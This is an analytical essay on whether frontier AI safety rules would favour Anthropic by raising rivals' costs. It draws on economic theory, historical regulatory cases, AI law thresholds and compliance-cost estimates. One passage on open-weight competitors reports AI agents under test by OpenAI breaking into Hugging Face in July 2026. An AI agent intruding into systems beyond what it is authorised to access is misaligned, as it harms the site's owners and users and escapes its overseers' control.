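In the economic model, a customer who leaves a rival can buy the same thing from the leader. But a business that uses a cheap AI model to sort its email may not need the most capable one, and if the cheap model's price rises, it may switch to another cheap model or do the work some other way. Raising the cheap model's costs does little for the leader, because the cheap model wasn't holding down the price of the best one. To profit the leader, a rule would have to raise costs for companies whose AI models customers see as close substitutes for the leader's. The leader in the economic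 model is also the firm with the largest sales, while in AI "leader" usually means the developer with the most capable model, which may be a different company.

The assumption that every rival is too small to affect the price is also doubtful. Several frontier developers are large enough to change their plans in response to each other. A company whose costs rise could cut its spending, or it could put more effort into its next model to win back customers. Salop and Scheffman acknowledged in 1986 that their model left out such counterstrategies and that markets with a few large firms needed more study.

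The 1984 and 1986 papers both leave out effects on demand. A safety rule might make customers trust AI products more and buy more of them from every company that complies. A developer could then profit from the rule without any competitor being worse off. If the rule made products slower or less useful, all developers could lose.

Whether a cost is fixed or marginal depends on the decision a company is making. A test that a developer must run once before releasing a model is a fixed cost with respect to sales, because it costs the same whether the model answers a million questions or a billion. By the reasoning above, it shouldn't affect the price of using a model that is already on sale. But for a company deciding whether to build another model, the test is a marginal cost. It could therefore slow a rival's progress without changing today's prices, an effect the 1983 formula wouldn't capture.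 The formula applies much more directly to a duty to monitor every user request, which adds to the cost of each use.

Scheffman and Higgins thought economists were far from producing research that would help much in complex cases involving product innovation. For AI, the largest gap concerns time. Suppose a rule makes a follower, a developer some months behind the leader, wait half a year before releasing its next model. The follower's cost of serving each customer may not change, but it will lose sales to anyone who has a better model on the market during those months. If a rule instead stops the leader but not the follower, the follower can catch up, and the leader may have to cut its price even though nobody's costs have risen. The formula would give zero in both cases. Estimating who gains from a delay requires knowing the follower's lag, which is the time it needs to reach the leader's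 current capability, and whether the rule would lengthen or shorten it.

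## Did safety rules in other industries shut out rivals?

Some safety rules have helped push small firms out of a market, but researchers have measured this in fewer cases than popular histories suggest. Later studies of a famous case have sometimes contradicted the first one. For example, studies of the American limit on cotton dust in textile mills reached very different results.

### Cotton dust

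Breathing cotton dust can give textile workers byssinosis, a lung disease. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limit on dust in the mills. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard*, an advocacy page, employers had four years to modernise their equipment and had to give workers respirators in the meantime. The mills' trade association challenged the rule in court, but the Supreme Court upheld it in June 1981. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1981), the decision raised serious doubts about using cost-benefit analysis to set such standards. The industry had therefore also lost a promising argument for a weaker standard.

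Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, nevertheless argued that some mills stood to gain. They used an event study, which compares a company's share price after some news with what the movement of the whole market would predict. If investors expect a new rule to raise a company's profits, its shares should do better than predicted. The study covered the monthly returns of fourteen textile companies over twelve months around 1980, when the standard took effect. Both the companies that used cotton and those that used man-made fibres did better than predicted. As in Salop and Scheffman's model, the explanation was that if compliance is expensive for the least efficient mills, the price of cloth can rise by more than the efficient mills' costs.

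Their second case was a 1973 Supreme Court ruling that kept the air in clean regions from getting much dirtier. The ruling made it harder to open new copper, lead and zinc smelters, and shares in companies that already owned smelters rose. The smelter result is easier to believe than the textile one because the burden fell mainly on plants not yet built.

A later, more detailed study did not support the textile result. *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) used daily share prices and seventeen events in the rule's history instead of one. No single event had a statistically significant effect on prices. Taken together, the events suggested that investors expected the rule to harm the industry or leave it unaffected. The best estimate was that cotton companies lost about 23 per cent of their market value, though the plausible range began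 at an insignificant loss. Larger cotton companies had no advantage over smaller ones. The later study deserves more weight because the earlier one used a year of monthly returns for fourteen companies, which also reflect everything else that happened to textiles that year.

Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, used company accounts from 1974 to 1991 instead of share prices. They measured how much revenue companies earned from their assets, equity and costs, allowing for competition from imports. The companies that survived the whole period looked more efficient after the rule, and large companies improved more than small ones. Mills had generally complied by buying modern machines, which made less dust and also spun and wove faster. However, more than half of the surviving textile mills' average efficiency score after the rule comes from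 1991 alone, a decade after the Supreme Court's decision.

The same study found that the number of small textile mill companies fell by 43 per cent, from 81 to 46, and the number of large ones by 24 per cent, from 21 to 16. The larger fall among small companies seems to fit what critics of regulation would predict, but in clothing manufacture, which the study also treated as subject to the rule, small companies declined by 46 per cent and large ones by 48 per cent. The timing doesn't fit well either. The number of textile mill companies fell by about 2.5 a year between 1974 and 1980, and by about 2.3 a year from 1980 to 1991. Some owners may have closed early because they saw the rule coming, but foreign competition was closing mills throughout the period. A company could also leave the count by merging or changing its main business, or move from small to large by growing.

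There is better evidence that the large mills changed their attitude. In *Cotton dust regulation*, Viscusi (1984) concluded that the rule had improved workers' health as expected and had cost much less than forecast. It still cost far more than the estimated value of its benefits, and there were much cheaper ways to get similar results. Yet the large companies now seemed to have an interest in keeping the standard in its original form. A company that has already paid for expensive machines has little reason to want a cheaper rule for competitors who haven't, so its opposition to a bill is weak evidence about whether it will later defend the law.

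Oster (1982), in *The Strategic Use of Regulatory Investment by Industry Sub-Groups*, generalised the point that firms in one industry may want different things from a regulation. Groups of firms can use it against each other, even if their trade association opposes it on behalf of them all. Another of her cases is a 1979 rule that let pharmacists replace branded drugs with cheaper generics. According to the summary by Moorman, Du and Mela (2005) in *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies*, large drug companies complained of higher costs but then began making generics themselves, which hurt smaller firms.

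### Food labels, meat and toys

Moorman and colleagues' study is one of the clearest measurements of a rule that drove out small competitors. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required American food manufacturers to print a standard "Nutrition Facts" panel on their products by May 1994, and limited claims such as "light". Moorman and colleagues tracked companies in many food categories before and after the change, and compared those with a large share of a category to those with a small one.

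On average the law had no effect on what companies did, but when the researchers separated companies by market share, they found that those with small shares became more likely to leave a category, while those with large shares gained distribution in shops without raising their prices. This is the pattern to expect from a fixed cost. Estimates of the cost of relabelling ran from $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion for 250,000 labels, or $5,600 to $9,200 a label, however many packets each label went on. Large companies had other advantages too. Pillsbury, which had its own laboratory and nutrition staff, had stepped up its analysis of its products three years earlier, when it saw signs of the coming rules.

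Meat inspection is a much older example, and the evidence about it is less precise. In the 1880s, refrigerated railway cars allowed the big Chicago packers to sell beef across the country for less than local slaughterhouses could. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust* (Libecap 1992) describes how the local firms responded by claiming that Chicago beef came from diseased cattle. European governments were already restricting American pork on health grounds. The federal inspection law of 1891 let the packers cite government inspection in response to both. It applied to meat for export or for sale in other states, so a slaughterhouse that sold only within its own state avoided the cost. The packers gained mainly because inspection made customers trust their meat, not because it made their local rivals' meat more expensive.

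In 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted the public, Congress made meat inspection much stricter. The big packers accepted inspection but objected to paying for it and to printing dates on cans, and they won on both points. Gabriel Kolko (1963), in *The Triumph of Conservatism*, treated the law as something the large packers had wanted, because it helped their exports and put smaller competitors under the same standards. He relied on what packers and politicians said and did, and did not count the firms that closed. Moorman and colleagues cite a 1986 study of the Pure Food Act, passed on the same day, which found that large firms were better placed to respond. Johnson, Mittelhammer and Blayney (1994) studied share prices under later meat rules in *Stock price reaction to regulation in the meat packing industry*. They found that a single regulatory announcement could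 change shareholders' wealth by as much as 4 per cent, and inferred that such rules often serve the industry as well as consumers.

The American toy law of 2008 more obviously favored large manufacturers. In 2007 Mattel, the country's largest toymaker, recalled large numbers of toys, many because of lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which required outside laboratories to test children's products. Consumer groups backed the law, and the toy industry's trade association had also called for mandatory testing. But the law let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if it could protect the staff from pressure by the rest of the company. In 2009 the Consumer Product Safety Commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories. Mattel could then test its own toys, while a woodworker who made a few hundred toys a year had to pay an outside laboratory.

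A test that costs $1,000 adds one cent to the cost of each toy in a run of 100,000 and $10 in a run of 100. Small makers protested that the law would ruin them, and in 2011 Congress relaxed some testing requirements for companies with revenue of up to $1 million that made no more than 7,500 units of a product. They still needed outside testing for lead paint. The claim that the law closed many small workshops rests mostly on the makers' own accounts. Mattel might not have gained much from their closing anyway, because few parents choose between a Barbie and a hand-carved train. It probably benefited more from testing in-house, which saved it money and time and which not every mass-market competitor could do.

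### Tobacco

The tobacco law of 2009 is closer to Yandle's original story, because Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, openly supported the same bill as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris's main competitors, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed it, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

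They had two good reasons for the nickname. Cigarettes already on the market on 15 February 2007 needed no approval, but the maker of a newer one had to show the FDA that it was substantially equivalent to an older product or that selling it was appropriate for public health. The law also restricted advertising, which a small brand needs more than Marlboro does. Two earlier studies listed by Moorman and colleagues support the second reason. One found that the 1970 ban on broadcast cigarette advertising hurt smaller companies more than larger ones. The other found that the shares of large tobacco companies did better than those of small ones after a 1960 agreement to stop advertising tar and nicotine levels.

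Still, Philip Morris didn't gain the predicted monopoly. It had about half of the market ten years later, much as before. The first new cigarettes the FDA cleared under the law, in 2013, were two Newports made by Lorillard, which had fought the bill. Philip Morris might have lost ground without the law, in which case a constant share would still be a gain, but we can't tell that from the share alone.

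The company also had motives that had little to do with its rivals' costs. In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied the company's internal documents and found that it hoped regulation would make it look legitimate and responsible and would improve its position in lawsuits.

### Data protection in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the nearest precedent in software. Since May 2018 it has required companies to have a legal basis, such as the user's consent, for handling personal data. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Privacy campaigners wanted the law, and large American technology companies lobbied to weaken the draft.

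Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the vendors whose code websites load for tasks such as showing advertisements and counting visitors. They recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. One week afterwards, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so the concentration of the vendor market rose by 17 per cent, on a measure that adds up the squares of market shares and so gives extra weight to big companies. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

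By the end of 2018, the overall fall in vendors and rise in concentration had both disappeared, but the effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. A critic who cites only the 17 per cent rise in concentration therefore omits that the overall rise lasted only a few months. The 15 per cent fall in vendors also needs careful interpretation, because the law was partly meant to reduce the number of companies that receive people's data.

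The effect on mobile apps seems to have been larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps left after the law took effect, and in the following quarters the number of new ones fell by half. The number of exits overstates the loss, because an app that almost nobody used counts as much as a popular one. The fall in new apps matters more, because some of the missing apps would have become popular. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that in the long run the law would reduce app use, and the benefit consumers get from apps, by about a third. Because the estimate depends mainly on comparing the store before and after the law, Google's other changes to the store in the same months could account for some of the estimated decline.

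In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2018) measured how investment in young European technology companies changed relative to investment in American ones. Their first estimates were that Europe had 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week and that the average deal raised 39.6 per cent less. American companies with European customers also had to obey GDPR, so the comparison may understate its effect. But some investors may only have been waiting to see how strictly officials would enforce it, and a fall that lasts a few months doesn't show that the companies never got their money.

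Large companies did not have to plan this advantage. A website owner who worries about a fine has reason to keep the vendor with the most lawyers, and a two-person app company must learn the same law as Google. Google and Facebook gained market share from the GDPR, which they had tried to weaken. The GDPR resembles the cotton-dust rule in this respect, but the evidence of a gain, at least a temporary one, is much better for the GDPR.

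### DuPont and the ozone layer

In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world's output, resisted controls for years, but in 1986 it supported international limits. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and in 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

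James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe (1997) argued in *There's money in the air* that DuPont's business interests help explain the change. CFCs had become a commodity that many companies could make, so profits were low. The substitutes were harder to develop, sold for several times the price, and suited a company with a large research department. But customers had no reason to buy an expensive substitute while the cheap chemical was legal. A worldwide ban would create the market, and DuPont was further ahead than most competitors in developing substitutes. It did not need an exemption or a say in the treaty's wording to have this advantage.

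DuPont's gain from the treaty is easier to explain than to measure. The company had to abandon working factories, and many customers found ways to do without its products. Electronics manufacturers, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to skip the cleaning. CFCs were also only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, so the treaty's effect is hard to see in its overall profits.

The Montreal Protocol worked, whatever DuPont earned from it. Countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances it controls. In 2022 the scientific panel that advises its members expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by about 2040 over most of the world, if current policies continue. An opponent in 1987 could have objected, with some justification, that DuPont, the largest producer, was supporting a ban that would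 burden its rivals. That objection would have justified examining the patents and the timetable, but it would have been a poor argument for continuing to make CFCs.

### How typical are the famous cases?

People usually retell a case because a company visibly profited from it. Yandle chose the scrubber rule and the owl for this reason, and his followers have added other cases. One chapter of *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (Boudreaux and Meiners), for example, describes how makers of tyre-pressure sensors benefited when Congress made the devices compulsory. The chapter puts the cost at several billion dollars a year, but the sensor makers gained from a guaranteed market, not from any burden on competing firms. Rules that cost the market leader most, or everyone about the same, rarely become anecdotes, so the collected cases can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

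Lists of academic studies have a milder form of the same bias. Moorman and colleagues list eleven studies, most of which found that a rule favoured large or established firms, but they chose studies that had looked for differences between firms. The survey *Is environmental regulation bad for competition?* concludes that environmental rules can favour large firms, discourage entry and give established companies new ways to keep competitors out. It is selective by its own description, and its conclusion does not show how often these effects occur.

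Studies that cover many industries are a better check. Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, examined American workplace-safety and environmental rules. They distinguished between rules that cost some firms more to obey even when officials treat everyone alike and rules that officials enforce more strictly against some firms. They concluded that large, unionised companies in the northern states were gaining wealth at the expense of small, non-union companies in the south. Moorman and colleagues also list a 1985 study by the same two economists on workplace-safety rules alone, and summarise it as finding that large unionised companies were "hurt less" than small non-union ones. That is a weaker claim, because under the condition in Salop and Scheffman's model, a firm that loses less than its rivals doesn't necessarily profit.

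Other broad studies disagree about who pays more. *How Large Small Plants Fare Under Environmental Regulation*, an article in the AEI Journal on Government and Society, found that after environmental rules arrived, industries with high pollution-control costs had fewer and larger plants. But Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013), in *Do environmental regulations disproportionately affect small businesses?*, used census data on American manufacturers to show that the cost of running pollution controls, per unit of economic activity, rises with the size of the plant and of the company. Their figures reflect exemptions and lighter enforcement for small firms as well as the cost of the equipment. The two findings can both be true, because a survey of operating costs doesn't count the plants that closed or never opened, and it leaves out the initial investment that may have deterred them. Even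 so, Becker and colleagues' result seriously challenges the assumption that small firms always bear the heavier burden.

The broadest study, *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023), supports the critics. It used machine learning to extract compliance costs from the documents for all significant American regulations from 1970 to 2018. These costs grew by $1 trillion over the period. When they rose in an industry, small firms' sales, employment, profitability and mark-ups fell, while those of large firms rose. The study covers all significant rules rather than a few famous ones, so it is the best evidence here that regulation commonly favours large firms. However, it is a working paper, and an average over thousands of rules is weak evidence about any one of them, particularly a rule that exempts small companies.

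Singla's comparison is also between large firms and small ones, so it is relevant to whether AI rules would hurt start-ups. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all large, and a rule that favoured them over everyone else could still weaken the one with the best model relative to the other two.

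## Whom would AI safety rules cover, and what would they cost each company?

Whether Anthropic would gain from a safety rule depends on which of its competitors the rule would burden. Its competitors include OpenAI, Google, Chinese laboratories and some of its customers, and the laws passed and proposed so far treat them differently. Most of these laws spare small companies or small models, so much of the argument is about where to set the threshold and how much a company has to pay once it crosses that threshold.

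### Who competes with Anthropic

OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI sell the closest substitutes for Anthropic's Claude, so in Salop and Scheffman's model they are the rivals whose costs matter most. Both are large enough that any rule on frontier developers would cover them.

Google and Meta can pay for compliance with money from their other businesses. Google was planning in June 2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and audit fees will not drive a company of that size out of the market. Google is also Anthropic's supplier and shareholder. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing, according to press reports on its prospectus cited in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In 2025, 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, according to 24 Chasa's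 *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, which cites Reuters. If a rule moved customers from Google's Gemini models to Claude, Google would lose sales but recover some of the money through cloud fees and its stake in Anthropic. Google could also retaliate. Anthropic warned investors that the big cloud companies might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

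Followers have less money and weaker models than the leading companies, but they may be growing fast. They are the companies most likely to cross a threshold in the next few years, and the dispute over exemptions is mainly about them.

Open-weight developers compete on price and on freedom of use. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the attack because Claude's safeguards blocked questions about hacking. PitchBook's investment researchers see less of a threat, writing in *Anthropic* (2026) that open-weight models were narrowing the gap on benchmarks but lacked the links to a company's other software that keep large customers from leaving. Both accounts could be right about different customers.

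Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories, which American law can't easily reach. A state can fine a company that does business there, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. According to Freedom Bunker's report of Amodei's November essay, American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. One figure measures time and the other performance, but both suggest that a rule that slowed only American companies would soon matter to the Chinese laboratories.

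Start-ups that build products on another company's model are its customers, and they also become its rivals if it sells a similar product. PitchBook credited Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, with 54 per cent of business spending on AI coding, so a start-up that sells a coding assistant based on Claude buys its main input from a competitor. Rules on training frontier models wouldn't apply directly to the start-up, but if it failed anyway, Anthropic would lose a customer as well as a rival.

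### The lead changes hands

The lead in AI is less secure than critics often imply when they speak of "the leader". In June 2026 Axios put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead could be fleeting. According to thezvi, Anthropic then had a difficult third quarter, when people disliked several of its models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. After Anthropic released Opus 5.5, he judged that it clearly had the best product again, at least until OpenAI's next release. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker.

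These judgements use different measures (business success, one blogger's opinion and a single index), so they can't show how often the lead changed. But three companies had a plausible claim to first place within six months. PitchBook estimated, as an analyst's rule of thumb, that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months. Amodei said that the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which implies a shorter half-life.

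Legislation is slower than this. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. A company that lobbies for a law can't know whether it will be the leader or a follower when the law takes effect. A self-interested company should therefore be wary of rules that favour whoever has the best model, and prefer rules that favour all large developers over small ones or that reward an advantage it expects to keep.

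A developer with many business customers could profit from a rule that made it harder for newcomers to win them over, even while a competitor had the better model. PitchBook argued that the cost of switching to another supplier lasts longer than any lead on benchmarks. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, trace this cost to the work a business does to build a model into its procedures, adapt it with its own data and write a library of instructions for it, much of which must be redone for another model.

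### Where the laws draw the line

A coverage threshold is the level of revenue, computing power or capability above which a rule applies. Laws on frontier AI usually count the arithmetic operations that a developer used to train a model, because this is easier to measure than what the model can do. Several also set a minimum size for the company.

| Law or proposal | Training computation | Size of company |
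|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in total annual revenue for the heavier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| EU AI Act, duties on these models since August 2025 | More than 10^25 operations | None |
| Anthropic's framework of June 2026 | More than 10^25 operations | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion spent on AI research and development |

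Amodei's November 2026 outline would also apply only to frontier companies, not smaller ones, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI.

California exempts companies below its revenue threshold only from having to publish and follow a detailed safety framework. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a basic report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

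The EU's law has no revenue condition. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", though the developer can contest this and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, test it against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, calls these duties the main exception to the lack of formal regulation in this area. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a start-up that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

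California counts a company's total revenue, including that of its affiliates, while Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would count only revenue related to AI. A bank or carmaker that trained one very large model for its own use would have the full duties at once under California's definition, but would be exempt under Anthropic's unless it also earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion on AI research. The research condition would cover a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything, such as a follower with patient investors, whereas California's heavier duties would not.

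Computing thresholds can also miss strong competitors. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters to process each piece of text and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per piece, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer models use more, but a developer that gets good results from little computation can stay outside the rules while taking customers from the companies they cover, which limits how much those companies could gain from regulation.

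California caps fines at $1 million per violation, whatever the company's size. Anthropic proposes civil penalties that would be tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. If that means a company's whole revenue, conglomerates would pay the most for the same offence. A fine of one per cent would cost Google's parent, which had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, several times what it would cost Anthropic.

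### What compliance would cost

Under Anthropic's June framework, The Decoder reports, a covered company would have to publish a safety framework, document its high-risk models, issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. It would also have to protect its models and infrastructure and use at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. Amodei's November outline would also require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Companies that train more models would pay for these assessments more often, so the requirement might burden Google, with its four new models since mid-October, more than Anthropic.

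Paperwork is the easiest cost to estimate. Suppose a company employs fifty people on compliance at $400,000 each per year, or $20 million in all. These figures are illustrative, not an estimate of what any law would require. The table shows how heavy annual costs of $5 million, $20 million and $200 million would be for companies of different sizes.

| Annual cost of compliance (illustrative) | Company with $65 billion in revenue | Company with $5 billion | Company with $500 million |
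|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.008% | 0.1% | 1% |
| $20 million | 0.03% | 0.4% | 4% |
| $200 million | 0.3% | 4% | 40% |

The company with $65 billion in revenue resembles Anthropic in the summer of 2026, but that figure is an annual rate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at the same pace. Its revenue in the twelve months to September was $35 billion, according to thezvi, and $20 million is 0.06 per cent of that.

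Percentages of revenue may understate the burden on a small company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so fifty compliance staff would be about one per cent of its workforce. A company with $500 million in revenue and the same revenue per employee would have about 76 people, and fifty would be about two-thirds of them. It would probably buy much of the work from outside or do it less thoroughly, and some of the work would shrink if it had fewer models. Even so, losing engineers and attention may matter more to a founder than the four per cent of revenue.

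The cost of outside evaluation is much harder to estimate. The American Conservative says that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and is paying it $1 billion over five years. This figure, the largest in the debate, needs better support. The article doesn't explain what the money buys, and Diario TI's account of Anthropic's evaluation partners names METR, the British government's AI Security Institute and an American agency, but not Accenture. If the figure is right, it comes to $200 million a year, as shown in the bottom row of the table. A company at the $500 million threshold could not afford that, though it would be a minor expense for Anthropic.

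But a contract that Anthropic signed voluntarily doesn't show what the law would require of a smaller company, which would have fewer models and staff for an evaluator to watch. METR, a non-profit evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. If charities or the government paid the evaluators, a developer would mainly have to provide staff time and access. The same legal duty could therefore cost a developer anywhere from very little to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, depending on who pays the evaluators and how closely they look.

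Security may cost more than paperwork or evaluation. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, built heavily restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and is replacing outside software with its own. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. At the $400,000 a year assumed above, 100 people cost $40 million a year, though Anthropic probably loses more by taking them off model development. Because a thief needs only one way in, a follower that had to meet the same standard would need many of the same defences.

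The charge against Anthropic depends on how much a law would add to each company's costs. Anthropic already does much of what it proposes, so a law requiring those measures would add little to its costs and a great deal to those of a competitor that does none of them, which supports the critics. However, according to Diario TI, Anthropic presents its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. A law would prevent it from dropping them if they became expensive, and the freedom to do so has some value to a company facing close competition.

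These sums are small beside what frontier developers spend on computing. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025. It spent $7.3 billion on computing that year and more than that in the first half of 2026. Its agreements with SpaceX's AI business will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that price, $20 million would buy less than five hours of computing under the agreements.

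Abiri argues that the costs of regulation are modest and that companies often recover them, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Those studies are a reason to doubt that safety rules must be ruinous, but they provide little evidence about how rules would affect a developer whose main fear is reaching the market three months late.

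### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, on 26 October. A company that misleads investors in such a document can face lawsuits, so the filing is a useful check on what Anthropic says elsewhere. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic told investors that quickly changing AI laws in many jurisdictions made the development, deployment and commercial use of AI uncertain. Anthropic also warned that other companies might not adopt similar safety measures.

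The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus presents regulation as a danger to the business, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic expects to lose from it. Lawyers write risk sections to warn about everything that could go wrong, and an expected gain wouldn't belong there.

According to thezvi's reading of the document, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down further only if the whole industry does, and it believes it would lose to its rivals if it didn't automate building its own models. A company in that position has a commercial interest in a rule that binds its rivals, whether or not its fears about safety are sincere.

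The prospectus also shows that rules that delay new models could seriously hurt Anthropic. The company has committed to spending at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years, and it can't cancel about 80 per cent of this or must pay it regardless of use, 24 Chasa reports. Its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so if a rule kept a new model off the market for several months, sales would suffer while Anthropic still owed these payments. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a delay that would put a smaller company out of business, but the delay would cost it far more than any likely audit bill.

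### The dispute over exemptions

Supporters of the thresholds argue that anyone who trains at the frontier can afford to comply, and the arithmetic mostly supports them. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, a $20 million compliance programme would add two per cent to that spending. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* defended the exemptions as a way to avoid harming companies that were unlikely to build frontier models. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, approved of that aim but reported that start-ups dispute whether the revenue conditions spare them. He wanted lawmakers to look at what companies experience instead of relying on a bill's wording.

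One objection is that the threshold penalises a smaller company for growing just as it starts to threaten the leaders. Suppose a company with $500 million in revenue makes a 20 per cent profit, or $100 million. If crossing the threshold costs it $20 million a year, it loses a fifth of its profit and has to grow to $600 million in revenue to earn $100 million again. A slow-growing company might well stay below the threshold for a while. But Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 per cent in its third quarter, which thezvi considered disappointing, and at that pace a company would make up the loss in about six weeks. The objection is therefore weak if compliance costs $20 million a year and the company is growing quickly. At $200 million a year it would be very strong, because the cost would be twice the company's profit.

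The leader's gain also depends on whether the smaller company burdened by the rules was holding down the leader's prices. A company at the threshold has less than one per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the summer of 2026, so losing it would hardly change the market today. A critic has to argue that some companies of this size would have become serious competitors without the rules. That is plausible, since Anthropic itself was that small not long ago, but nobody can identify those companies in advance.

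Critics also worry that lawmakers will lower the threshold later, once the agency and its forms exist. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend updates to the legislature, and the European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament. Either process could raise the threshold as easily as lower it. In his outline, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad federal preemption, which would stop states from passing their own rules. This is a sensible position for someone who wants strict safety rules, but a start-up exempt from the federal law could still face a state with a lower threshold.

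A scheme that exempts small firms can still be harmful. According to The American Conservative, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric during the Great Depression, proposed a plan to organise American industry into associations that would support prices. The plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees.

The remaining complaint is that suppliers pass their costs on to exempt companies. Whether they do depends on the kind of cost. A supplier would probably raise its prices to cover monitoring every request, but not to cover an annual audit. Start-ups that had built their products around one model would find it hard to avoid the increase by switching to another. Exempt companies can also face more paperwork because of their customers. Burnat and Davidson model buyers who require a minimum level of documentation before they will adopt an AI product. If large customers came to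 expect the documents that the law requires of frontier developers, they might ask small vendors for them too, and a legal exemption would not prevent that.

Mehta suggests making a developer's duties grow with a score for each model rather than drawing a sharp line, an approach he borrows from banking regulation. The score is the computation used in training, multiplied by one factor for how independently the model can act and another for how widely people use it. Each factor runs from zero to one, where one is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A follower whose model had a tenth of the leading model's reach would, other things equal, have a tenth of its score. If the leader's reach then doubled while the follower's stayed the same, the follower's score would fall by half. Such a rule would put most of the burden on the leading companies, so they could not easily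 use it to hold back followers. But Mehta would also let officials decide how strictly to apply the requirements, and a large company has more staff to argue its case to them.

### Why fixed thresholds cover more companies over time

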